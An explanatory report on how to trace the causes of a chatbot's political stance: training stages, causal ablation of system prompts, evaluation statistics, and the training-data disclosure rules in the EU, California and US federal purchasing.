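# Which parts of an AI system are transparent, and which explain its behavior

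## The parts of an AI system and what it means to explain a behavior

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A chatbot runs the model repeatedly, adding one token each time, until the answer is complete. Developers train the model in several stages and then add other components around it, such as standing instructions, search tools and filters. When a chatbot sides with one party to a dispute or shows an odd habit, the cause may lie in any of these training stages or components, and people outside the company can usually inspect only some of them.

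A *behavior* is something a model does at a measurable rate on a stated set of prompts. A *stance* is a behavior in which the model consistently supports or opposes a position across differently worded questions. A screenshot of one answer is not enough to establish either, because the model may well give the opposite answer on the next try.

### The parts, in the order in which they act

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released nearly everything that went into it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each training stage in *Olmo 3* and publish the data, code, logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training).

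Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The developers run up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text through the model. After each batch, the training program adjusts the *weights*, the numbers that together with the architecture make up the model, so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses 100 billion tokens of more selected material, with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in this mix, so a habit that seems to come from later fine-tuning can begin in midtraining. A short stage of training on long documents completes the base model.

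Three further stages turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference optimization (the Olmo team uses a method called DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. All three stages change the same weights as pretraining did, so the weights file has no separate section that contains the fine-tuning. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that fine-tuning does not add a detachable filter to a neutral core.

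Once the chatbot is in service, the weights stay fixed, and the surrounding software prepares the model's input and handles its output. The *system prompt* holds the operator's instructions and precedes the user's message every time the model runs. A search tool may add web pages, and a memory system may add notes from earlier conversations. The software joins all this into one sequence of text, called the context, from which the model computes its probabilities for the next token. A sampling rule then picks each token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks one other than the most probable. Filters may block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user.

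How much a person can literally read varies greatly between the parts of an AI system. The dataset sizes below are for the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, as listed in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025).

| Part | What a person can read in it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Web pages, papers and code as plain text | 4.05 TB |
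| Midtraining data | Selected text, question-and-answer sets, worked reasoning | 180 GB |
| SFT data | Example conversations | 3 GB |
| DPO data | Pairs of answers with a preference | 810 MB |
| RL materials | Tasks (here mainly mathematics and code), scoring programs, logs | Varies |
| Weights | 7 billion numbers | About 14 GB at two bytes each |
| System prompt | Ordinary sentences | One line to many pages |
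| Filters, search, memory | Blocking rules, retrieved pages, stored notes | Varies |

Developers of an *open-weight* model let anyone download the weights but may keep the rest private. A *fully open* model, such as Olmo 3, also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints.

### Three answers to "why did it say that?"

Suppose a city is debating a tax on sugary drinks, and a retailers' association runs a chatbot on its website. When asked about the tax in different ways, the chatbot argues against it in 80 out of 100 answers. Its system prompt contains the line "Answer as the owner of a corner shop would."

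One explanation for the behavior is that line, since opposition falls to 30 answers in 100 when it is deleted. The line is an *immediate cause*, which means it is present when the model runs and the behavior would occur less often, or not at all, without it.

Another explanation is that the pretraining corpus contains thousands of trade-magazine articles in which shopkeepers complain about such taxes. If the developers had left those articles out, the same line in the prompt would have produced opposition in only 40 answers out of 100, because the model would not have learned what shopkeepers tend to think. The articles are a *training cause*, meaning data, a reward or a training choice without which the model would not have learned the behavior.

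A researcher with access to the weights could give another explanation, based on the *internal mechanism*, the computation that produces the behavior. While the model processes the shopkeeper line, a pattern appears in its *activations*, the intermediate values it computes, and raises the probability of words like "burden" and "small business". If the researcher suppresses that pattern, the opposition fades, even though the prompt and the training data are unchanged.

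All of these accounts are true at once, so it is a mistake to use one to rule out another, as in "it was only the prompt, so the training data is fine". The causes also can't be assigned separate shares of the behavior, because they interact. In the example, the drops of 50 and 40 points add up to 90, but there were only 80 points to explain.

Biologists have long made a similar distinction. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019), in *Machine behaviour*, borrow it from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who separated the mechanism of an animal's behavior from its development, function and evolutionary history. Fully understanding a bird's song, for example, requires knowing both how the bird learned it and how the species evolved. Rahwan and colleagues use "mechanism" for both the trigger of a behavior and the machinery that produces it. Separating the two is useful for language models, because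 a person who can read the trigger in a prompt often can't see the machinery. Researchers can also establish that some property of the training data gives rise to a behavior and, as *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) notes, still have no explanation of how the model implements it.

Which explanation is most useful depends on how someone plans to use it. The retailers' association can stop its chatbot from campaigning by editing one line, but a developer planning the next model would want to know about the magazines.

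### What makes a causal claim true

Each of the explanations above has the same form: change this part, hold the rest fixed, and the rate of the behavior changes. Philosophers call this an interventionist account of causation. In the version laid out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, the effect on an outcome Y of changing X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, is a difference between two expected values:

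effect = E[Y | do(X = x), B] − E[Y | do(X = x′), B]

Let Y be 1 when an answer opposes the tax and 0 when it does not, and let X be whether the shopkeeper line is present. B is everything else, including the weights, the questions, the temperature and the search results. The effect of the line is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, or 50 percentage points.

The "do" means that somebody sets X rather than just observing it. A falling barometer goes with storms because air pressure drives both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause rain. Comparisons between finished products are mostly observations. If chatbots with long system prompts are more cautious than chatbots with short ones, the prompts may be the reason, or the companies that write long prompts may also fine-tune more heavily for caution. To find out, somebody has to change the prompt and keep the model the same.

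The change also has to affect the behavior only through X. In a drug trial, patients may recover because they were given a pill, regardless of what it contained. Deleting the retailers' entire system prompt has the same problem. Along with the shopkeeper line, it could remove an instruction to answer in two sentences, and two-sentence answers may be more one-sided because they have less room. Replacing only the shopkeeper line with a neutral one of similar length is a cleaner test.

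Because the definition includes B, a causal finding holds for the circumstances in which somebody tested it. For example, in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice of which a varying share was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. Answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the harmful share rose when reasoning was switched off. Whether the harmful data had a detectable effect on behavior therefore depended on the reasoning setting, which operators change to save money.

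Absences can also be causes. On this account, a gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death because watering would have saved it. Likewise, a chatbot may take one side of an issue because nobody told it to present both, or because its training data contained few examples of the other view.

A causal claim can be true even if nobody can make the change it describes. The moon causes the tides, although nobody can move the moon. But proving a causal claim is harder when the change is hard to make, and some parts of an AI system are far harder to change than others. Deleting a line from a prompt takes seconds. Changing the pretraining corpus means training the model again, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate took about 56 days on 1,024 processors for their 32-billion-weight model, at a rental cost of $2.75 million. Much of the evidence about the effects of training therefore comes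 from substitutes for the experiment that would prove them.

### Why readable parts may explain nothing

The counterfactual standard also explains why people often have access to a part of a system without understanding the system's behavior. Anyone can download the 7 billion weights of the smaller Olmo 3 model. Reading them at one per second would take about 220 years and would not explain the model's answers about taxes, because a single weight means nothing apart from the others and nobody can tell by looking at it how the answers would change if it were larger. Rahwan and colleagues made the general point before chatbots were common that someone who has the source code or the model structure may still be unable to predict what the system will do.

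The pretraining corpus fails to explain a behavior for different reasons. Every sentence in it makes sense, but reading all of it at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30,000 years. Even a sentence that matches the behavior may have contributed nothing to it.

A line in a system prompt is at the other extreme. It takes a moment to read, it applies to every answer, and anyone with the means to run the model can remove it and count the answers again. But a short text can also be misleading. The shopkeeper line would explain nothing if the chatbot still opposed the tax in 80 answers out of 100 without it.

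### Measuring a stance before tracing it

Counting a behavior again assumes that the first count was reliable. If a system appears to hold a stance only because of how one question was phrased, an investigator who tries to explain that stance will find causes for something that does not exist.

Ceron and colleagues start from 239 policy statements taken from voting advice applications in seven European countries, such as a proposal that childcare be free for at least three days a week. Each statement comes in six forms: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combine every form with 12 wordings of the instructions and sample 30 answers to each combination at temperature 1, which gives 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement. They convert agreement and disagreement into numbers between +1 and −1, reversing the sign when agreeing means opposing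 the policy, and average these to get the model's stance. An average near +1 or −1 means that the model takes the same side almost regardless of the wording, while one near 0 means that its answers shift between sides.

The reversed forms catch a common problem, which is that some models tend to agree with whatever statement they receive. A model that agrees both with "the city should tax sugary drinks" and with "the city should not tax sugary drinks" has no stance on the tax. Its answers cancel only if the reversed forms have the same total weight as the others. With four forms in one direction and two in the other, a model that always agrees would score +0.33.

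Comparing a model with those of other developers helps avoid blaming one company for a behavior common to all. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from nine developers write for and against 14 political topics, and another model judged whether each pair of texts was equally helpful to both sides. The judge rated 14.5% of pairs uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and the imbalance was in the same direction for all 11 models. Someone who had tested only one of them might have looked for the cause in that developer's system prompt.

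Refusals should be counted separately, because an average over only the remaining answers would mix a model's stance with its pattern of refusing. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) told models about an imaginary user's politics before asking survey questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts, and its failures to answer were more frequent when the user was conservative.

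### The sampling error of a stance

Suppose that the chatbot opposes the tax in 150 of 1,000 answers and a comparison model does so in 120 of 1,000. The rates are 15% and 12%, and the difference is 3 percentage points. If the answers are independent, a rate p from n answers has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of two separate samples add up:

standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85/1000 + 0.12 × 0.88/1000) ≈ 0.0153

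The standard error is about 1.5 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed gap, from almost exactly 0 to 6 points. The data are compatible with any difference from a negligible one to one twice as large as the observed gap.

In practice the answers are rarely independent. A thousand answers may come from 50 questions sampled 20 times each, and a question that provokes opposition once tends to provoke it again. The standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation among them. With m = 20 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the variance grows 4.8-fold and the standard error rises from 1.5 to about 3.3 points, which is larger than the whole difference. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the corrected standard error on some popular tests was more than three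 times the uncorrected one. Kaplan cites an estimate by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Raising the number of samples per question from 20 to 2,000 lowers the standard error only from 3.3 to 3.1 points. Spreading the original 1,000 answers over 200 questions, with five samples each, lowers it to about 2.0. For the same reason, Kaplan writes six paraphrases of every question and treats the question, with all its paraphrases, as the independent unit. Similarly, the 2,160 answers per statement in Ceron and colleagues' protocol give a precise estimate of the stance on that statement, but the estimate for a whole policy area depends on how many statements cover it.

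Two easy steps improve the comparison further. The first is to give both models the same questions and subtract their results question by question, which removes the part of the spread that comes from some questions being more provocative than others. Miller describes this for two models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it to larger groups. The second is Kaplan's null test, which compares a model with itself. Any difference between two runs of an unchanged model is the noise level of the test. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, this difference can be larger than the published gap between two different models.

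### How far wording and format move political results

Standard errors account only for random variation from sampling questions and answers. A test can give a precise result that is due to its wording, and several studies from 2026 have measured this effect.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked ten models matched pairs of questions that differed only in loaded vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change in wording reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models. The closed models varied widely, with GPT-6 Luna at 20.9% in multiple choice and the other two below 1%. Loaded terms do carry slightly different meanings, so some of these reversals may be reasonable responses to a different question. Question format also mattered, since the open-weight models' multiple-choice and free-text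 answers fell on the same side of the scale in only 70.6% of matched cases.

Amayuelas and colleagues asked for ten passages under neutral instructions for each combination of model, language and topic, and placed each passage on a scale between the model's own arguments for and against. Differences among those ten passages made up 88% of the total variance. The share stayed the same at temperature 0, which rules out random sampling as the source. However, the ten prompts also asked for different genres and different aspects of the topic, and the method places single passages rather imprecisely, so 88% overstates the effect of paraphrasing alone. Of the remaining, systematic variance, the language of the prompt accounted for 62% and the choice of model for 12%. They translated their prompt phrases only once, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of a language from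 the effect of their wording in it.

The answer format can even reverse a ranking of models by bias. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Mistral model was the most biased of three models when it had to pick from fixed options and the least biased when it answered freely. Anyone trying to find what in training caused Mistral's greater bias would first have to specify the answer format in which it appears.

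The Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that many studies have given to language models, can assign a political position to a model that ignores the propositions. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed the test's scoring formula and ran eight open-weight models through 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer format and option order. Changing only the language often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10. More worryingly, a model that always picks the first option scores +4.36 on the social axis, which looks like a marked authoritarian leaning. Reversing the order of the options in half of the runs cancels this error, but the same model then scores at the exact center and looks like a moderate. The smallest model in the study did score near the center, and its individual answers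 pointed in the expected political direction 50% of the time, the same rate as chance.

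## Taking stock of what the developer has disclosed

After measuring a stance and finding it stable, an investigator can list which of its possible causes are open to inspection. For each part of the system, the investigator records what the developer has released, when, and for which model version, and then grades the part. A part is *testable* if outsiders can change it, rerun the system and count the behavior again. It is only *readable* if they can study it, or a description of it, but can't change it.

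Publishing part of an AI system isn't enough to make it testable. Suppose the retailers' association posts its chatbot's full system prompt online. Visitors can read the shopkeeper line, but they can't remove it if they can reach the model only through the association's website. If the developer also sells the same model through an API, a programming interface that lets customers write their own system prompt, anyone can run the model with and without the line. A description alone can't be tested this way. For example, the phrase "publicly available web data" may suggest where a stance came from, but it doesn't give an investigator any articles to remove.

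### Four levels of openness

Most language models sit at one of four levels, which differ in how many parts an outsider can test.

| Part | Closed model with a system card | Closed model with a published prompt | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hidden or described | Testable if the API accepts other prompts | Testable with any prompt, though the developer's own app may use a hidden one | Testable |
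| Weights | Hidden | Hidden | Testable | Testable |
| Fine-tuning data | Described | Described | Described | Testable |
| Pretraining data | Described | Described | Described | Testable, at the cost of retraining |
| Training code and checkpoints | Hidden | Hidden | Mostly hidden | Testable |

OpenAI's o3 is a closed model with a *system card*, a report on a model's training, test results and risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI with publishing risk evaluations and evidence of how well its safeguards work. But it gives the company no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, and at most 3 of 34 for information about the data, computing power and methods used to build it.

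Anthropic's Claude 4 is also closed, but the company earned every point for disclosing how the model should behave, including one for publishing the default system prompt of at least one product. xAI also publishes prompts for its Grok chatbot. These prompts cover only the developer's own products. A business that builds a chatbot on Claude writes its own instructions and may keep them private.

Anyone can run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 or Meta's Llama 4 on any prompt, look at its activations and train it further. But the developers disclose little about how they trained these models. DeepSeek earned one of five points for describing the properties of its training data, because it stated the total size. It earned two of twelve for explaining how it acquired the data.

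The fully open models include Olmo 3, Apertus (from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich) and Marin (a project that began at Stanford). Outsiders can in principle test every part of these models, although retraining one at full scale costs millions of dollars. But public disputes over a chatbot's politics are mostly about closed products, and a cause found in Olmo 3 is only a hypothesis about those products.

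### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' index is the main attempt to measure disclosure across the industry. Its 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 cover the resources that went into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored all items separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then dispute their scores or supply more information, which raised the average by almost 10 points. A low score may therefore partly reflect a company's unwillingness to take part.

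The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was the weakest area. The five indicators on its properties cover its size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether the description would let others replicate it. Companies earned 15% of these points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 31% of the points for disclosing how they acquired the data, but only IBM named the sources of its licensed data.

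The total score is a poor guide for someone tracing a stance, because a point for terms of use or water consumption counts as much as a point for open weights. DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download, scores 32, while Amazon, whose model is closed, scores 39. AI21 Labs earned 92% of the points for data acquisition and none for data properties, so an investigator can learn much about where its data came from but not how much of it concerned a given subject. The index also leaves out non-profit and academic developers, so it does not cover the fully open models described above.

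Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, so the fall from 58 to 40 does not mean that companies withdrew a third of what they used to disclose. Another 55 indicators are new, and the remaining 36 are modified, split or merged versions of earlier ones, often with stricter requirements. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point with a vague description of several capabilities. To earn that point now, it has to list the capabilities for which it specifically optimized the model after pretraining.

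The group of companies also changed. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the four newcomers scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Of the companies the researchers approached, 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

Comparing a single disclosure across years is safer. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not, which is a loss of information under any scoring system. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores describe models that were current in May 2025.

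### The European template for training data

Some disclosures no longer depend on a company's goodwill. The EU's AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market, including providers of open-weight models, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the fields in three sections:

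- General information: the provider, the model, the types of data (such as text or images), the amount of each type in one of three very broad ranges, and general characteristics of the data.
- Data sources: the large public datasets, limited information about licensed and other private datasets, the crawlers that collected web pages, their behavior and the collection period, a description of the scraped content, basic information about user data, and the models that generated any synthetic data.
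- Processing: mainly the steps that matter for copyright and for removing illegal content.

Providers must also list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or the top 1,000. The summary has to cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but the mandatory fields do not cover web pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering. The template does not require providers to list individual works or give the exact mix of sources.

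If a chatbot opposes a tax on sugary drinks, a completed template might show that a particular trade magazine was among the most heavily scraped sites, and so that the model had an opportunity to learn from it. The template could not show whether the magazine affected the chatbot's position. A small site with hundreds of fierce articles about the tax would probably not be on the list.

The field on synthetic data may be more useful. If a provider names another publicly available model as the source of training examples, an investigator can ask that model the same questions. Finding the same stance in its answers would be a good lead, though both models might have learned it from similar web pages.

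### California's AB 2013 and the case against it

California's AB 2013 has been in force since January 1, 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022, with exemptions for security, aviation and defense. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve items that a developer must post on its website:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
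3. the number of data points, for which ranges are enough
4. the types of data points
5. whether any of the data falls under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. the period of collection
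11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

Five of these require only a yes or no, and none covers the viewpoints in the data or how much of the data concerns any given subject. An earlier draft of the law required a "description of each dataset". The Californian law firm ECJ notes that legislators replaced this with a "high-level summary" because detailed disclosures could let competitors infer a developer's selection of data. The firm also doubts that a list of sources that doesn't show who supplied which dataset would reveal much.

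xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had published no decision by November 28, so the duty to disclose still applies. The company argues that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. California treats the summaries as factual product information and argues that they help people judge where a system's biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in support of the law, makes a similar case for informing users.

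California's point about bias is only partly convincing. A summary can point to a type of source worth investigating, but the twelve items don't contain enough information to decide between that source and any other.

As Popular AI describes it, OpenAI's published summary groups the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, with collection beginning around 2018. Suppose that one OpenAI model opposes the drinks tax and an earlier one does not. The stance could have come from trade magazines in the public or partnership data, from human trainers who preferred answers sympathetic to shopkeepers, or from synthetic examples that contained it. The summary is compatible with each of these explanations. It also covers the company's systems together, so it cannot explain why the two models differ.

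### Federal purchasing rules on "unbiased AI"

US federal rules come closest to covering political stance, but the information they require goes to government buyers, not to the public. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued its own guidance on the two principles. Vought's memorandum expires in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

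Agencies must always request four things from a vendor: the acceptable use policy, the available model, system or data cards, user guides and a way for users to report violations. They may ask for more if they need it:

- what the developer did in training that affects factual accuracy
- the system prompts, especially on contested or uncertain subjects
- the types of output that filters block
- the use of red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to provoke biased output
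- any training outside the US, and changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one, such as a foreign country or a US state
- results and methods of bias tests, for example with pairs of prompts on political topics
- accuracy and bias benchmarks
- tools for controlling and comparing models and for showing the sources of an answer
- changes by a reseller, such as an added prompt or further fine-tuning

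An agency that has the system prompt and can run the model without it can test whether the prompt is an immediate cause of the model's behavior. Neither the European nor the Californian summary makes this test possible. A paired-prompt evaluation would also show whether there is a stance to explain. The memorandum is less helpful for identifying causes in training, because it advises agencies not to demand weights where possible and does not tell them to request a breakdown of the training data.

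That gap matters because the order prohibits developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Measuring a stance in the outputs does not establish that the developer intended it. If the stance persists without the system prompt, the agency would need records of the fine-tuning data or the reward to tell whether the developer chose it deliberately.

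### When an accurate disclosure explains nothing

Suppose two developers scrape the same 1,000 domains, including 40 trade magazines for food retailers. The first leaves the magazines at 0.1% of the training text. The second wants more business writing, so it filters out much of the other text and repeats the magazines until they reach 5%. Both publish the same accurate list of domains, but the list doesn't show that the magazines' share of the training text is fifty times larger for the second model.

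An investigator needs to know the stage at which each data source entered training, as well as its share of the corpus. In Olmo 3, the 100 billion tokens of midtraining are less than 2% of the training text, but the developers selected them for their effect on the finished model. A breakdown of the whole corpus by volume would make this material look unimportant.

A model's stance may also result from what the developer filtered out. If a quality filter discards most public-health pamphlets and keeps the magazines, the list of scraped sites will still include the health agencies, so a reader would conclude that the model had learned from both sides. To find the cause, an investigator would need the filter's rules and a count of documents before and after filtering.

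### Checking a disclosure against the deployed model

A disclosure can also be incomplete, or describe another version of the model. In a copyright case against it, Meta identified nine magazine issues over a 17-year period as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* quotes the judge as saying that this number "seems rather fanciful to me". The judge doubted it because a collection of magazines would rarely contain so few issues, but this doubt does not establish which other issues Meta used.

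The model's version is the easiest thing to check. An investigator can compare the model name and date in a disclosure with the identifier the API returns and the developer's change log. All 13 companies in the index publish a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, do not disclose how they number and retire versions. A system card from March may therefore describe a model that the company has since changed without renaming it.

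For an open-weight model, a checksum (a short code computed from a file) can confirm that two people have the same weights, but not that the developer's own website runs them. The website may run a later version or a copy stored at lower precision to save money.

Checks on training data are more indirect. The EU template names the crawlers and the collection period, so a website's owner can search its server logs for their visits. A logged visit doesn't show that the pages survived filtering. An investigator can also give the model the beginning of an obscure passage from a source the developer doesn't list and see whether the model completes it word for word. If it does, the text was almost certainly in the training data, perhaps as a copy on another site. Failure is weak evidence that the text was absent, since models can't recite most of what they trained on.

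In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a more reliable solution, an audit trail, which is a tamper-evident log that connects each deployed version with its data, prompts, settings and approvals. They point out that organizations often can't reconstruct which version was in service when something went wrong. Even a cooperative developer then couldn't confirm that a disclosure matches the model that produced the behavior. A log would fix this only if the developer recorded events as they happened and let someone outside the company inspect the log.

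### Why developers withhold information

Developers most often appeal to trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint, which calls its datasets and their use "valuable precisely because they are not public". On appeal, xAI added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. The argument is strongest for the information that an investigator needs. Rivals can guess that a developer used Wikipedia and news sites, but they would need many experiments to find the best proportions, order and filters. The European Commission accepted this argument when it left the exact mix out of its template to protect how providers curate their data.

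Copyright gives developers another reason not to disclose their training data, since a list of sources can be used as evidence against them. Wan and colleagues write that the ongoing lawsuits encourage developers to keep this data secret, and mention that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Copyright is much less of a reason to withhold a system prompt or instructions for human trainers, because a company usually writes these itself.

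Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations or web pages full of personal details, but a weaker reason to withhold totals. For example, a developer could report how many fine-tuning examples discuss taxation, and which way the preferred answers lean, without exposing anyone's messages.

Scores in the index vary widely, which suggests that companies have a good deal of choice despite these pressures. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that each company's priorities matter more than any constraint the companies share. But IBM may also have less to lose by disclosing. It sells mainly to businesses, as do other companies that score well in the index, and it puts the cost of its 8-billion-weight Granite 3 model at about $10 million. A company that spends far more on a single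 model has more reason to keep its methods secret.

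## Testing whether the system prompt is the cause

The system prompt is the easiest part of an AI system to test. Testing it takes a fixed set of questions and a few hours.

### The removal test

1. Obtain the exact text of the prompt, including any examples and tool instructions.
2. Ask each question several times with the full prompt and count the behavior.
3. Ask the same questions without the prompt, using the same model version and settings.
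4. Restore the prompt, then remove or replace one line at a time.
5. Run the suspected line alone.
6. Compare the rates, taking their standard errors into account.

The retailers' chatbot might produce these results:

| Prompt | Answers opposing the tax |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 80 of 100 |
| No prompt | 28 of 100 |
| Shopkeeper line replaced with a neutral one | 30 of 100 |
| Two-sentence limit removed | 77 of 100 |
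| Shopkeeper line alone | 75 of 100 |

The shopkeeper line produces nearly all of the prompt's effect on its own. The prompt can't explain the 28 answers that oppose the tax when there is no prompt, so their cause is probably in the weights.

Removing one line at a time can miss the cause when two lines have the same effect. Suppose the prompt also contains "Defend the interests of our members", and either line is enough to produce the opposition. Deleting one changes almost nothing, so an investigator who tests them separately would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing large blocks of the prompt first, then narrowing the search, is safer.

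To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, an investigator needs about a dozen independent answers per version. Detecting a fall from 15% to 12% takes about 2,000 per version. Testing many lines also produces false alarms. Of 40 lines with no effect, two will on average pass the threshold by chance, so any line that seems to matter is worth testing again on new questions.

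Engineers call this kind of test an ablation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one from April 2026. Anthropic had added a line to the system prompt of its programming tool, Claude Code. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal testing before release had found no harm. After users complained about declining quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the line four days after releasing it.

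Two changes outside the prompt also caused complaints: a lower default setting for reasoning effort and a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning. The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like one general decline. Someone who tested only the prompt could have found one real cause but missed the other two.

### Where outsiders can run the test

Open weights give the most control over the prompt, but testing them covers only the model, not the developer's own app. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) noted that DeepSeek and Meta released weights without disclosing the prompts of their hosted services. In its November update, the institute found that only Anthropic and xAI, out of eight companies, published system prompts for their leading models.

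An API is usually good enough for this test, but the model may still receive instructions when the prompt field is empty. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's published files included text that the company adds before requests to Grok models on its API.

If a model is available only through a consumer app, outsiders can't remove the prompt, but they can watch for changes. Kröger and Barkett adapt a statistical test for this purpose in *Don't Change My View* (2025). They ask a model the same questions several times on two occasions and convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the vectors from each occasion and measure how similar the two averages are. Then they shuffle the answers to each question between the occasions many times and recalculate the similarity. If few shuffles produce a similarity as low as the original, the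 difference between the occasions is unlikely to be due to chance.

To test the method, the researchers changed prompts themselves. With GPT-4o, the method detected 73 of 77 prompts that introduced a religious bias and raised one false alarm in 23 comparisons without a change. The researchers also compared Grok 4's published prompt with a version to which they had added a conservative Christian worldview. The method was right in all 37 comparisons with a change and all 13 without one.

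The method is so sensitive that even typing errors in a prompt can register as a change. It also doesn't show whether a change came from a new prompt, new weights or different search results. It is mainly useful to someone tracing a stance for dating a change, so that the date can be compared with the developer's change log.

### How far a prompt can shift bias

In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) compared putting a description of the user in the system prompt with putting it in the user's message. They tested six models from three companies with 50 descriptions, such as a socialist, a Christian or a union leader. For each type of user, the model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative the text was from 0 to 1.

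If s(i, j) is the negativity of the text about group j written for user i, the bias for that group is the largest gap between users:

B(j) = max over i of s(i, j) − min over i of s(i, j)

A model that describes centrists in the same tone to everybody has a bias of 0 for centrists. The table shows the average bias over all groups with the system prompt, minus the average with the user's message.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
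|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the same information came from the user, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who judge issues case by case. In a second experiment, six models ranked cases for scarce resources such as donor organs. In five of them, adding a description to the system prompt changed the rankings more than adding the same information to the user's message.

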